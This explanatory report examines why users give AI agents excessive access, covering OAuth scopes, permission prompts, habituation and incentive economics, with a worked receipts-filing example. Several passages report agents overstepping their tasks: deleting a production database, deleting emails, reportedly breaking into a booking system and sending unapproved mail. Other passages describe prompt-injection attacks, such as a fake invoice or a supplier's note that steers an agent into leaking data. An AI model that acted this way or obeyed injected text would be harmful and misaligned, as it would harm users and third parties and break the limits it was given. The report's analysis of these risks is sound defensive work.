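# Why users give AI agents too much access, and how platform defaults shape it

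## How an AI agent gets access, and what counts as too much

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by searching a mailbox, running a command on a laptop or paying an invoice. The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the details (search mail, for messages containing "receipt"), and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, and this repeats until the task is finished or stuck. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) also includes credentials and an objective in its definition of an agent. The credentials determine what the agent can reach, and the objective is usually a sentence or two of plain English from the user.

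Overgranting means giving an agent more access than its task needs. Consumers can do it when they connect a personal mailbox, and employees when they connect a work one, which gives the agent access to the employer's data as well. Administrators can do it when they set the rules on what each person or program can do in a company's cloud account (identity and access management, or cloud IAM), and developers when they connect tools and keys to an agent that other people will use. Two companies shape the choice. The platform runs the agent and sets its permission screens, prices and defaults (the settings that apply when the user chooses nothing). The account provider, such as a mail service or a bank, holds whatever the agent is trying to reach.

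### Three moments of granting

An AI agent first gets access when the user connects an account. Most services handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets users give another service's software access to their account without sharing the password. The agent's developer decides beforehand which permissions to request. When the user clicks "connect", the account provider shows a page listing these permissions, and the user accepts or declines. Each item on the list is a scope, a named bundle of access such as "read all mail". If the user accepts, the provider issues a token, a digital key that the agent's software attaches to every later request. The provider rejects any request outside the granted scopes, so an agent with a read-only token cannot send mail, as the email-software vendor Nylas notes in its guide to email scopes.

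Many agents now connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose optional authorisation layer builds on OAuth. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), MCP ties each token to one client, one user's consent and one set of scopes on a single server, and the server executes a tool call if the token is valid.

That check leaves out the details of the task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "transfer $100 from my account to Bob". The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers. The user must agree or give up the task, and the bank never learns the amount or recipient the user specified. Finer scopes would only partly help, because some values do not exist until the task is under way, so no menu of scopes can list "a quarter of my balance". Most OAuth tokens are also bearer tokens, so anyone who holds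 one can use it.

The timing of consent is also a problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts held that March, and argues that one-off consent is poorly suited to tasks that branch. In its example, an agent booking a restaurant gives the user's address to the first place it tries. The booking fails, and the agent has already shared the address before it reaches a restaurant the user might have preferred.

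The next chance to grant access comes while the agent works, when a permission prompt shows one proposed action and asks the user to allow or deny it. Unlike a scope, a prompt can show details such as the recipient or the exact command. But each prompt adds friction, the time and effort that a choice takes. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one request to tidy up a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

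Platforms therefore offer ways to avoid the permission prompt. Under auto-approval, actions run without one. Under automated review, a second model checks each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. Users cannot always tell which of these is in effect. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they selected "Needs approval" in one of them, the Claude chatbot, it created an email draft without asking. They attributed this to an automated reviewer that users were not told about. Because the product is closed, they inferred this from its behaviour and a log entry in the browser.

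People also give access in advance. A standing rule is a decision (allow, ask or never) that covers a whole class of later actions. Some users write these rules in a settings file, but many more probably make them by clicking "always allow" on a prompt, which turns a judgement about one action into a policy. Wang and colleagues observe that these clicks only widen an agent's boundaries, since no product they examined had a principled way to narrow them again. Rules also differ in how they are enforced. A plain-language instruction not to touch a folder works only if the model complies, whereas a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach, restricts the agent whatever it tries.

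An agent can also have access that nobody consciously granted. A coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs with the developer's own rights, so it can open a file of saved passwords or use a cloud session that is still logged in, though no permission screen ever appeared. Developers who build agents also give them broad access, but on purpose. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes this to the appeal of flexible execution, which tempts developers to load broad tools and credentials at the start. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) states a simple argument for limiting access instead: an agent cannot misuse a credential that it never received, however capable it becomes.

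Most products combine several of these methods. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders or network addresses, 15 asked for approval at run time and 14 accepted written rules, an average of just over two methods per product. These categories do not exactly match the three moments, because a user can set a boundary before or during a task.

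### Three measures of excess

The usual standard for an agent's access is least privilege. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this rule in 1975, writing that programs should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For decades companies applied it loosely, giving people access by role (accountant, engineer) because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that this reason doesn't apply to agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software could immediately work out the permissions needed.

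The access an agent needs depends on the user's request. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of the add-on "skills" that extend agents, therefore defines excess relative to the task. For example, uploading a report to an address is fine if the user asked the agent to send it there, but excessive if she asked only for an analysis.

There are at least three ways to measure overgranting:

- access that the agent holds and never uses
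- access that the task does not need
- access that the user would refuse if she understood it

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through her email and file this year's receipts. The app requests the broadest Gmail scope, which Google describes as the right to read, compose, send and permanently delete all mail, and she accepts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives a similar case, an email summariser that can send or delete mail without confirmation, as a common example of excessive permissions. Over the first month, the agent reads her mail, saves copies of the receipts to a folder and deletes the original messages, treating deletion as part of filing. It sends nothing. She likes the emptier inbox and plans to have the agent write to shops about missing receipts next month.

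| Access | Did the agent use it? | Did the task need it? | Would she refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all mail | Yes | Yes, to find the receipts | Perhaps, once she remembers what else is in there |
| Send mail | No | No | No, she wants it for next month |
| Delete mail | Yes | No | No, she likes the result |

The three measures give different results in every row. Checking a log of the agent's activity would flag only sending as too much access. An account provider can easily compute this measure for millions of accounts because it doesn't require knowing what anyone wanted. But it treats whatever the agent did as justified, including deletions, and it flags rights that someone needs only rarely.

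Comparing the agent's access with its task shows that deletion is excessive, but the available scopes may not let the user grant only what the task needs. If filing means saving copies elsewhere, Google's read-only scope is enough. If it means labelling the messages inside Gmail, Nylas matches that job to the "modify" scope, which by Google's description includes sending. A user who wants only labels therefore has to grant the right to send as well. Even read-only access can be too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* defines least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, which object it acts on and how much data comes back to the model. Read-only access looks minimal as a choice of tool, but it lets the agent open every message the user has when it needs only a few dozen receipts.

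A somewhat narrower option now exists. Google's terms will require agents to reach Gmail through Google's MCP server from 1 February 2027. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, found on 26 November 2026 that the public version could search, read, draft, label and trash mail but not send it. This is a closer fit than the "modify" scope for a user who wants labels, but the server also could not download attachments, and many receipts arrive that way. Google reserved sending for approved partners, and Anthropic's connector for Claude already advertised the ability to send.

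Access the user would refuse is the hardest of the three to measure and arguably matters most. In the receipts case, the user might refuse the only access the agent both uses and needs once she realises that her mailbox also holds letters from her doctor and password-reset links for her other accounts. To find out, a researcher has to explain the access to her without steering her answer, and the next user may answer differently. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel service and too permissive for someone who never wants those details shared.

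### Two routes to harm

Unused access does no harm by itself. The first way access causes harm is overreach, where the agent does more than the user asked. Deleting the original receipts is a mild case, though the tax office may later ask for them. In a severe case in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. Wang and colleagues trace the loss to a sandbox whose settings gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) uses the term "excess-authority errors" for actions that go past the reasonably sufficient minimum for a task, which separates the act from the access that made it possible. How often agents make these errors depends heavily on the model and the test. In one set of 544 scenarios,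 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

Limiting an agent's access does not prevent all overreach. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly broke into the system and removed someone from a waiting list, presumably without having been granted that access. Email is a more everyday concern. *Claude can help manage your email inbox* (Egbon, 2026) warns consumers against letting the agent send messages without their approval. In August 2026, a small blog called The AI Downside collected testers' complaints about an assistant named Instinct, including an email that nobody had approved and inbox content that kept appearing hours after a tester had revoked access. These individual accounts don't show how common such events are.

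An outsider can also misuse the agent's access by hijacking the agent or stealing its token. Hijacking usually works by prompt injection. A language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence planted in a web page or an email for a command. An agent that reads a whole mailbox reads whatever strangers send to it. In the receipts case, an attacker could email a fake invoice telling the agent to forward any password-reset messages. An agent with read-only access might try to comply but couldn't send anything from the mailbox, although another connected tool could still leak the data. An agent that can send email can carry out the attack, and if it can also delete email, it can remove the evidence.

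*OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a report of an agent falling for phishing much as a person would. Account providers are poorly placed to notice when this happens. When Sharma and colleagues simulated calls that kept the permitted action but changed the amount or the recipient, scope-based checks allowed all of them. A scope restricts which actions an agent can take, not the amount or recipient, so the result would be the same with a better model.

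An attacker who steals an agent's token can reach the user's account without going through the agent. In the April 2026 breach of Vercel, a web-hosting company, an employee had signed up for an AI app with a work Google account and granted it broad permissions, and an attacker then stole the app's token. The attacker didn't need the employee's password or a way past the second login step, according to an outside security executive quoted by IT Brief New Zealand. Permission prompts, automated review and sandboxes all act on the agent, so they can't stop a thief who presents the token directly to the account provider. The damage then depends on how broad the token's scopes are and how soon it expires or someone revokes it.

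There are four competing explanations for why people give agents so much access. The attention explanation is that people see so many permission requests that they stop reading them. The incentive explanation is that broad access saves time for the person granting it, while other people bear much of the risk. The design explanation is that apps request too much and account providers offer too few narrow options, so even careful and expert users grant more than the task needs. The last explanation is that broad access is often the right choice, because nobody can list in advance everything a useful agent will need and the expected harm is smaller than the benefit.

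## The attention explanation: people stop reading permission prompts

According to the attention explanation, users stop reading permission prompts because the prompts are frequent, nearly always concern harmless actions, and are often hard to interpret even for someone who tries. Approving is almost always the right answer and the fastest way back to work. After enough repetitions, users approve by reflex, including the rare action they would have refused. In its strongest form, the explanation applies even to conscientious experts, who should also start approving by reflex, though it might take them longer.

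### How approving becomes a reflex

Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that a person sees often and that rarely matters. A user would probably read the first few permission prompts because they are new, find them harmless, and approve them just as she would have without reading. She would then start to recognise prompts by their look and position, and answer before taking in the words. She would rarely notice a mistake, because an approval that gave away too much usually looks no different afterwards from one that didn't. A dangerous request would appear in the same box with the same buttons, so she would likely approve it too.

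Users also approve prompts for other reasons. Some never notice that a screen lists permissions. Others read the list and don't understand it. Others understand it but decide that checking isn't worth their time, which the incentive explanation covers. These differences matter for design because clearer wording helps people who read the list without understanding it, but not people who have stopped looking.

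### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Most of the evidence on attention comes from phones and web browsers. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions once, just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. A similar share of the observed group looked, 4 of 24 (the researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help). Ten more knew about the list but skipped it, and the remaining ten didn't know that the page they had just passed through listed permissions.

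Habituation explains only part of this. Three of the ten who skipped the list said, without being asked, that they used to look at it and had stopped. One participant had once worried about apps requesting her location, but stopped worrying as more and more apps did so. Habituation can't explain the people who had never noticed the list, two of whom mistook the page for legal terms.

Users also understood permissions poorly. Of 302 survey respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, 8 got all three right. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls. The scoring was strict, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Even so, many users who read the screen would have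 misunderstood it. Still, a fifth of the observed group could describe an installation they had cancelled because of permissions.

Research on browser warnings gives a more favourable picture of users. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share usage data. Felt worked at Google, and Akhawe had been an intern at Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Users clicked through 7% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. They clicked through 33% of SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a site's identity, in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome.

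Habituation would predict roughly this pattern. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas many SSL warnings came from legitimate but misconfigured sites. Chrome also repeated its SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to proceed. Within Chrome, the most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for expired certificates, a rarer error. Users also clicked through the common error faster, with about half of the click-throughs coming within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

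The same numbers are evidence against the idea that users ignore every warning, since someone who never took in the text would click through every type of error at the same rate. Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. Some older laboratory studies did record rates that high, but the field data does not support the figure. Browser warnings urge the user to turn back, whereas a typical permission prompt gives no advice.

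### What asking at the time of use improved

Users who accept an app's permissions at install may still object to how it later uses them. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected data or functions. They then showed participants screenshots of moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. The phones had allowed all 423 requests shown, but participants wanted to block 35% of them, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. These refusals were hypothetical, so no app stopped working when a participant said no.

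Apps used the sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds, which was too often to ask the user about each request. Three quarters of all logged requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running.

Android 6.0 adopted a compromise that Apple's iOS already used. An app had to ask the first time it needed a sensitive resource such as the camera, and the system reused the answer from then on. Users could refuse one permission and still use the app, and the request usually appeared while they were doing something that explained it. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, tested how well a user's first answer predicts later ones. They followed 131 people for an average of 32 days, occasionally asking whether they would have allowed a request an app had just made. Reusing the first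 answer would have matched their wishes 84% of the time. Many of the mismatches occurred because the context had changed. A user might share her location with an app to find a nearby shop but object when the same app uses it for advertising.

People answering these later prompts appeared to consider their decisions. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia et al., 2021), from the University of Toronto and Google, recorded about 36,000 decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions. Participants denied 16.7% of requests overall, including 26.9% of those they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. When asked for their reasons straight after a decision, they mostly mentioned features they wanted or thought the app shouldn't need, and seldom said they wanted to dismiss the prompt. They knew that a research app was recording them, which may have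 made them more careful.

An explanation from the app cut the denial rate from 15.4% to 7.1%. Users may have understood the request better, or any explanation may reassure people. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that many of the purposes apps gave were incorrect.

Asking later did not make users content with everything they had granted. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017), a study run largely by Google researchers, followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of requests and were comfortable with 90% of those grants at the time. At the end, the researchers asked how comfortable they would be with apps on their phones having specific kinds of access, such as seeing their pictures, without mentioning that the apps already had it. Participants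 were not at all comfortable in 29% of these cases. Some of the apps predated the study, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that people can read a prompt, agree to it and later dislike what they granted.

### What is different about agents

In the phone studies, people made reasonable decisions when prompts were few. Cao and colleagues' participants each made about 21 permission decisions in 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, permission prompts require developers to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions every day. A heavy user of a coding agent could therefore see as many prompts in a morning as a phone user saw in a month, which matters if attention wears out with repetition.

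Agent prompts are also harder to read. Android's designers could write a short description for each permission because there was a fixed list. An agent can propose any command, so a coding agent's prompt may show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a shell script that opens with error handling, and the user has to work out whether the script does what she asked.

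Sometimes even reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run "cargo build", a routine command that compiles a program written in the Rust language. If the project includes a malicious component, the command can also read the user's private login key and change her system settings, but the prompt shows only "cargo build".

Agent prompts also interrupt the user. A phone prompt usually follows something the user just did, such as pressing the camera button, but an agent's prompt follows a step the agent chose, possibly while the user was working on something else. The user has to stop, recall what the agent was doing and judge whether the step fits, while the agent waits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving prompts because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, without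 trusting the agent any more than before.

The larger risk of prompt fatigue is that users get rid of the prompts altogether, which gives the agent lasting access, whereas a reflexive click on "allow" approves only one action. In a 16-person study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 people said they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Zhong and colleagues write that users worn down by frequent prompts often approve everything blindly or turn on auto-approval, and that repeated requests to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox push users to disable the sandbox entirely. Their evidence comes from reports of problems. In Anthropic's usage data, which covers more ordinary work, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started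 with the checks off.

Turning off prompts fits the attention explanation less neatly than it first appears, because a developer who does this has noticed them. She may have become unable to attend to them, or she may have decided they weren't worth the interruption. The two cases look the same in a settings log.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

The most quotable evidence that users don't pay attention to agent prompts comes from Anthropic's announcement of 7 August 2026, which reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic infers from the 97% figure that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company was explaining why it would replace most manual approval with automated review by default, so it had a reason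 to present manual approval as weak.

Careful review of mostly harmless prompts would also produce a high approval rate, so a high rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped reading. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous (a made-up figure, since nobody has published the real one). A perfect reviewer who refuses only dangerous actions approves the other 499, or 99.8%. A user who approves everything without reading has a rate only 0.2 percentage points higher, but blocks none of the dangerous actions.

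| Reviewer facing 500 prompts | The one dangerous prompt | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges danger perfectly | Refused | 0 | 99.8% |
| Never reads | Approved | 0 | 100% |
| Catches the danger, refuses some other steps | Refused | 14 | 97% |
| Misses the danger, refuses some other steps | Approved | 15 | 97% |

At this base rate, Anthropic's users refuse fifteen times as many prompts as there are dangerous ones. Presumably, many of those refusals are not about security but come from users who want the job done differently. The last two rows both match the reported 97% exactly, but the prompts make only one of those two users safer.

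The conclusion would change if dangerous prompts were common. If 10 in 100 prompts were dangerous, a user who refused only 3 in 100 would be approving at least 7 of the 10 dangerous ones. An approval rate is therefore evidence of missed dangers only when combined with an estimate of how many prompts were dangerous.

The figure for plans has a similar problem. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and users might send one back because it misreads the request, takes a clumsy approach or does too much. Far more than 1 plan in 500 probably deserves changes. The gap between 3% and 39% could therefore come entirely from what users were reviewing, even if they looked equally closely at both. The 39% does show that Claude Code users don't accept whatever the agent puts in front of them, though they may well review some things more closely than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203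 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some type of action without close review.

Better evidence would compare how often people refuse dangerous prompts with how often they refuse harmless ones. Researchers can measure this by planting dangerous prompts among ordinary ones, as Anthropic did in an experiment with paid testers, most of whom approved the planted command. To show habituation, researchers would need to find that people refuse dangerous prompts less often as they see more prompts, while the danger and the wording stay the same. Without evidence of that decline, a low refusal rate could just as easily mean that people never understood the commands.

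Response times can also help show whether someone read a prompt. Someone who approves a long command faster than anyone could read it hasn't read it, whatever the command does. A slow answer is weaker evidence that they read it, since they may have been away from their desk. Researchers can also ask people to describe a prompt immediately after they answer it, as Felt and colleagues did with the Android install page. Asking users later which approvals they regret can identify access they didn't want, but it doesn't show whether they read the prompt, because the phone studies show that people can regret a decision they made with full attention.

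### Remedies

If users' attention is scarce, the obvious remedy is to show them fewer prompts. Akhawe and Felt recommend that designers estimate how many warnings a system will produce before they build it. In a 2017 study, Wijesekera and colleagues trained software to predict each user's answer from their past decisions and the circumstances of the request. The software asked the user only when its prediction was uncertain. It matched participants' wishes about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for reusing the first answer, and needed fewer prompts.

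This may not carry over to agents. The phone software learned from answers to survey questions about individual requests. Developers of an agent platform would be tempted to use clicks on real prompts instead, and if those clicks are reflexive, the software will learn to approve everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against this use of repeated approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* more modestly proposes that "always allow" cover only a limited scope, such as one folder, rather than everything a tool can do. Users who click it just to dismiss a prompt then give away less access, and similar requests within that scope no longer interrupt them.

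A second remedy is to describe consequences in plain language. Instead of showing a raw command, the prompt could state which files will change and, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, whether the user can undo the action. This would help people who read prompts without understanding them. But the software would have to predict the consequences, which is difficult when, as in the "cargo build" example, the harmful effect isn't in the command itself.

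Sometimes an earlier step makes the current one harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Even an attentive user would probably say yes, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

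Their proposal, consequence-oriented approval, uses monitoring software to record what the agent does and which data goes into each file. The approval screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. She can check that statement by opening the recorded steps behind it. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so she still decides whether it is one.

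Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom used one of four approval screens for 12 decisions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and also adding the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The new screen contained the same facts as the log, organised around the consequence, and participants using it approved 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The extra benefit of organising it is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the conventional prompt to 85.8% with the new screen.

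The experiment is better evidence about comprehension than about habituation, because half the requests were unsafe and 12 decisions were too few for anyone to get bored. The statements on the screen were also correct by design, whereas the monitoring software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. A user who came to rely on its summaries could be worse off when it missed a violation.

Decisions also took longer on the fuller screen, with a median of 33 seconds against 16 for the conventional prompt. Someone who gets a hundred prompts a day would spend 55 minutes reviewing them on the fuller screen, so the design is practical only if something else has already removed most of the prompts.

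## The incentive explanation: broad access saves time and others bear much of the risk

According to the incentive explanation, a developer gives her agent broad access because restricting it takes time every working day, while the harm this might prevent is rare and would fall partly on her employer, its customers or the people in her address book. She may understand the permission prompts and still be unwilling to spend 55 minutes a day reviewing them. She would make the same choice even if every prompt were clear and she read them all. By this account, she will restrict the agent only if doing so takes less time or she bears more of the harm herself.

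### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

The argument predates agents. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, defended users who ignored the standard security advice of the time, such as choosing strong passwords, checking web addresses for signs of fraud and heeding certificate warnings. Herley pointed out that everyone who follows such advice spends effort on it every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth following only if it took less than about a second a day.

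Herley reached a similar result for phishing. He estimated that it caught about 0.37% of users a year and that each victim lost ten hours, an average of 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average time lost to phishing. Adding the stolen money barely changed the result. Herley put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult, and banks appeared to refund nearly all of it. US rules capped customers' liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if they reported it within two days, even if they had written their PIN on their debit card.

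Under Herley's test, security advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is less than the harm multiplied by how much the advice reduces the harm's probability. Security experts often describe the worst case without accounting for its probability. If a harm strikes one user in a hundred each year, the worst case is a hundred times the average yearly harm per user, so a user who ignores the warning may be estimating the risk more accurately than the expert.

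Herley gives two reasons for ignoring advice. Some precautions take more effort than the losses they prevent would justify, no matter who bears those losses, so skipping them is good for everyone. Others are worth the effort overall, but the benefit goes to someone other than the person who takes the precaution. A bank customer who expects a full refund, for example, has little financial reason to take even an easy and effective precaution. The incentive explanation depends on this second reason, because if restricting agents isn't worth the time overall, broad access is the right choice.

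### How losses fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. Computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but not even $1 to stop attackers using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian had not measured either amount. Herley instead uses "externality" mainly for the effort that online crime and security advice impose on users. Agents involve both kinds of externality, since a platform that adds a prompt takes up the user's time, and a user who turns prompts off puts other people's data at risk.

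Moral hazard arises when people take less care because someone else will bear the loss and can't easily observe how careful they are. The classic evidence in computer security comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's fraud claim had to show that the customer was cheating or pay a refund. British banks could usually insist that their machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reports that British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, and attributes this to staff who grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Comparing a few countries can't rule out other causes.

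An employee who connects an agent to her work mailbox puts customers' emails at risk without their knowledge. Her employer may know that the agent has access, but would have to study the logs to learn whether she considered each permission prompt or clicked "always allow" to dismiss them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. A bad order can affect the supplier, a rival firm and, if the item matters for safety, the workers who rely on it, none of whom agreed to let an agent place orders. An agent might also repeat the mistake forty times before anyone checks, which a human clerk would be unlikely to do.

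Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the problem to grow. In their economic model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of using an agent for a task, but the cost of checking the work falls much less because it depends on human time. Eventually it becomes "privately rational" for firms to use agents without checking them, while other people bear much of the risk. The prediction depends on whether software can take over the checking. Catalini and colleagues doubt that it can, because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it reviews. If automated review works well, checking would get cheaper too, and the gap between the two costs would shrink.

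### A worked example

On this view, a user restricts her agent only if:

> cost of restricting < (yearly chance of harm) × (loss) × (share of harm the restriction prevents) × (share of the loss the user bears)

The last factor is 1 for society as a whole but usually smaller for the user, so some restrictions are worthwhile for society but not for her. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has good estimates of the chance or size of these losses.

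Suppose a developer answers 40 prompts a day at 10 seconds each, works 220 days a year and earns $60 an hour. The prompts take about 24 hours a year, which costs $1,467. Suppose also that without them, her agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, perhaps by leaking a customer database. The expected loss is $2,500 a year, so the prompts save society money only if she catches more than about 59% of harmful actions. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the planted command, so their catch rate would be too low.

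She could instead spend three hours ($180) narrowing the agent's access, for example by giving it a read-only token and a copy of the database without customers' names. If this halves the risk, the total benefit to everyone is $1,250 a year. But if she bears only a tenth of the loss, her share of the benefit is $125, which is less than the work costs her, so she skips it.

| Precaution | Cost in the first year | Value to everyone together | Value to a user who bears a tenth of the loss |
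|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, if she catches every harmful action | $1,467 | $2,500 | $250 |
| Prompts, if she catches half | $1,467 | $1,250 | $125 |
| Narrower access that halves the risk | $180 | $1,250 | $125 |

With these numbers, turning off prompts that catch half of harmful actions is sensible for everyone. The costly mistake is failing to narrow the agent's access. Once she narrows it, the remaining expected loss is $1,250. The prompts cost more than that, so they wouldn't be worth keeping even if she caught every harmful action.

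Her decision depends on the assumptions. She would narrow the access if she bore more than 14.4% of the loss, or if the three hours of work lasted two years without maintenance. If the yearly chance of harm were 0.05%, narrowing the access would be worth only $125 to everyone combined, and she would be right to skip it. Keeping broad access can therefore be a failure of incentives or a sound decision, depending on the chance of harm, which nobody knows.

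The example also assumes that the user bears all of the lost time, which fits a freelancer better than an employee. An employer pays for the hours its staff spend on prompts, so an employee who bore a tenth of both the time and the loss would make the choice that is best for society. She may grant too much access when she feels the delay more than the risk, which seems common at work. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies and found that the drawbacks and benefits employees expected from complying were key to whether they followed security rules. *Comply or die is dead*, based on interviews with 126 employees, points to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

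### Do people take more care when more is at stake?

Users who weigh benefits against risks should be more careful with dangerous requests, whereas the danger should make no difference to users who approve everything by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, supports the incentive explanation on this point. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same about unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 56.1% said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

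People were also less careful when they had less time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything." Reading a prompt takes no longer before a deadline, but the lost time matters more. A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which fits the attention explanation as well as the incentive one.

Another result fits the incentive explanation less well. Among respondents, 30.8% said they were more careful at work than with their own projects, but people who mainly protect themselves should do the reverse. One possible reason is that even a small share of a loss at work can exceed the entire loss from a personal project. In the worked example, a tenth of the loss is $50,000, far more than most personal projects are worth. An employee could also lose her job over a serious mistake. Users at work evidently don't ignore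 losses that fall partly on others, though they may still give them too little weight.

These answers are self-reported, and someone who says she checks every deletion may not always do so. The respondents were also volunteers, many of them recruited through online communities and professional contacts.

Consumers show a similar pattern. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what data it could share. Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. They withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases where the task needed it. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary, but shared it 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly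 believed the agent needed it. People may be less careful in practice, since no real data was at stake and participants had been asked about privacy beforehand and warned that the agent might collect too much.

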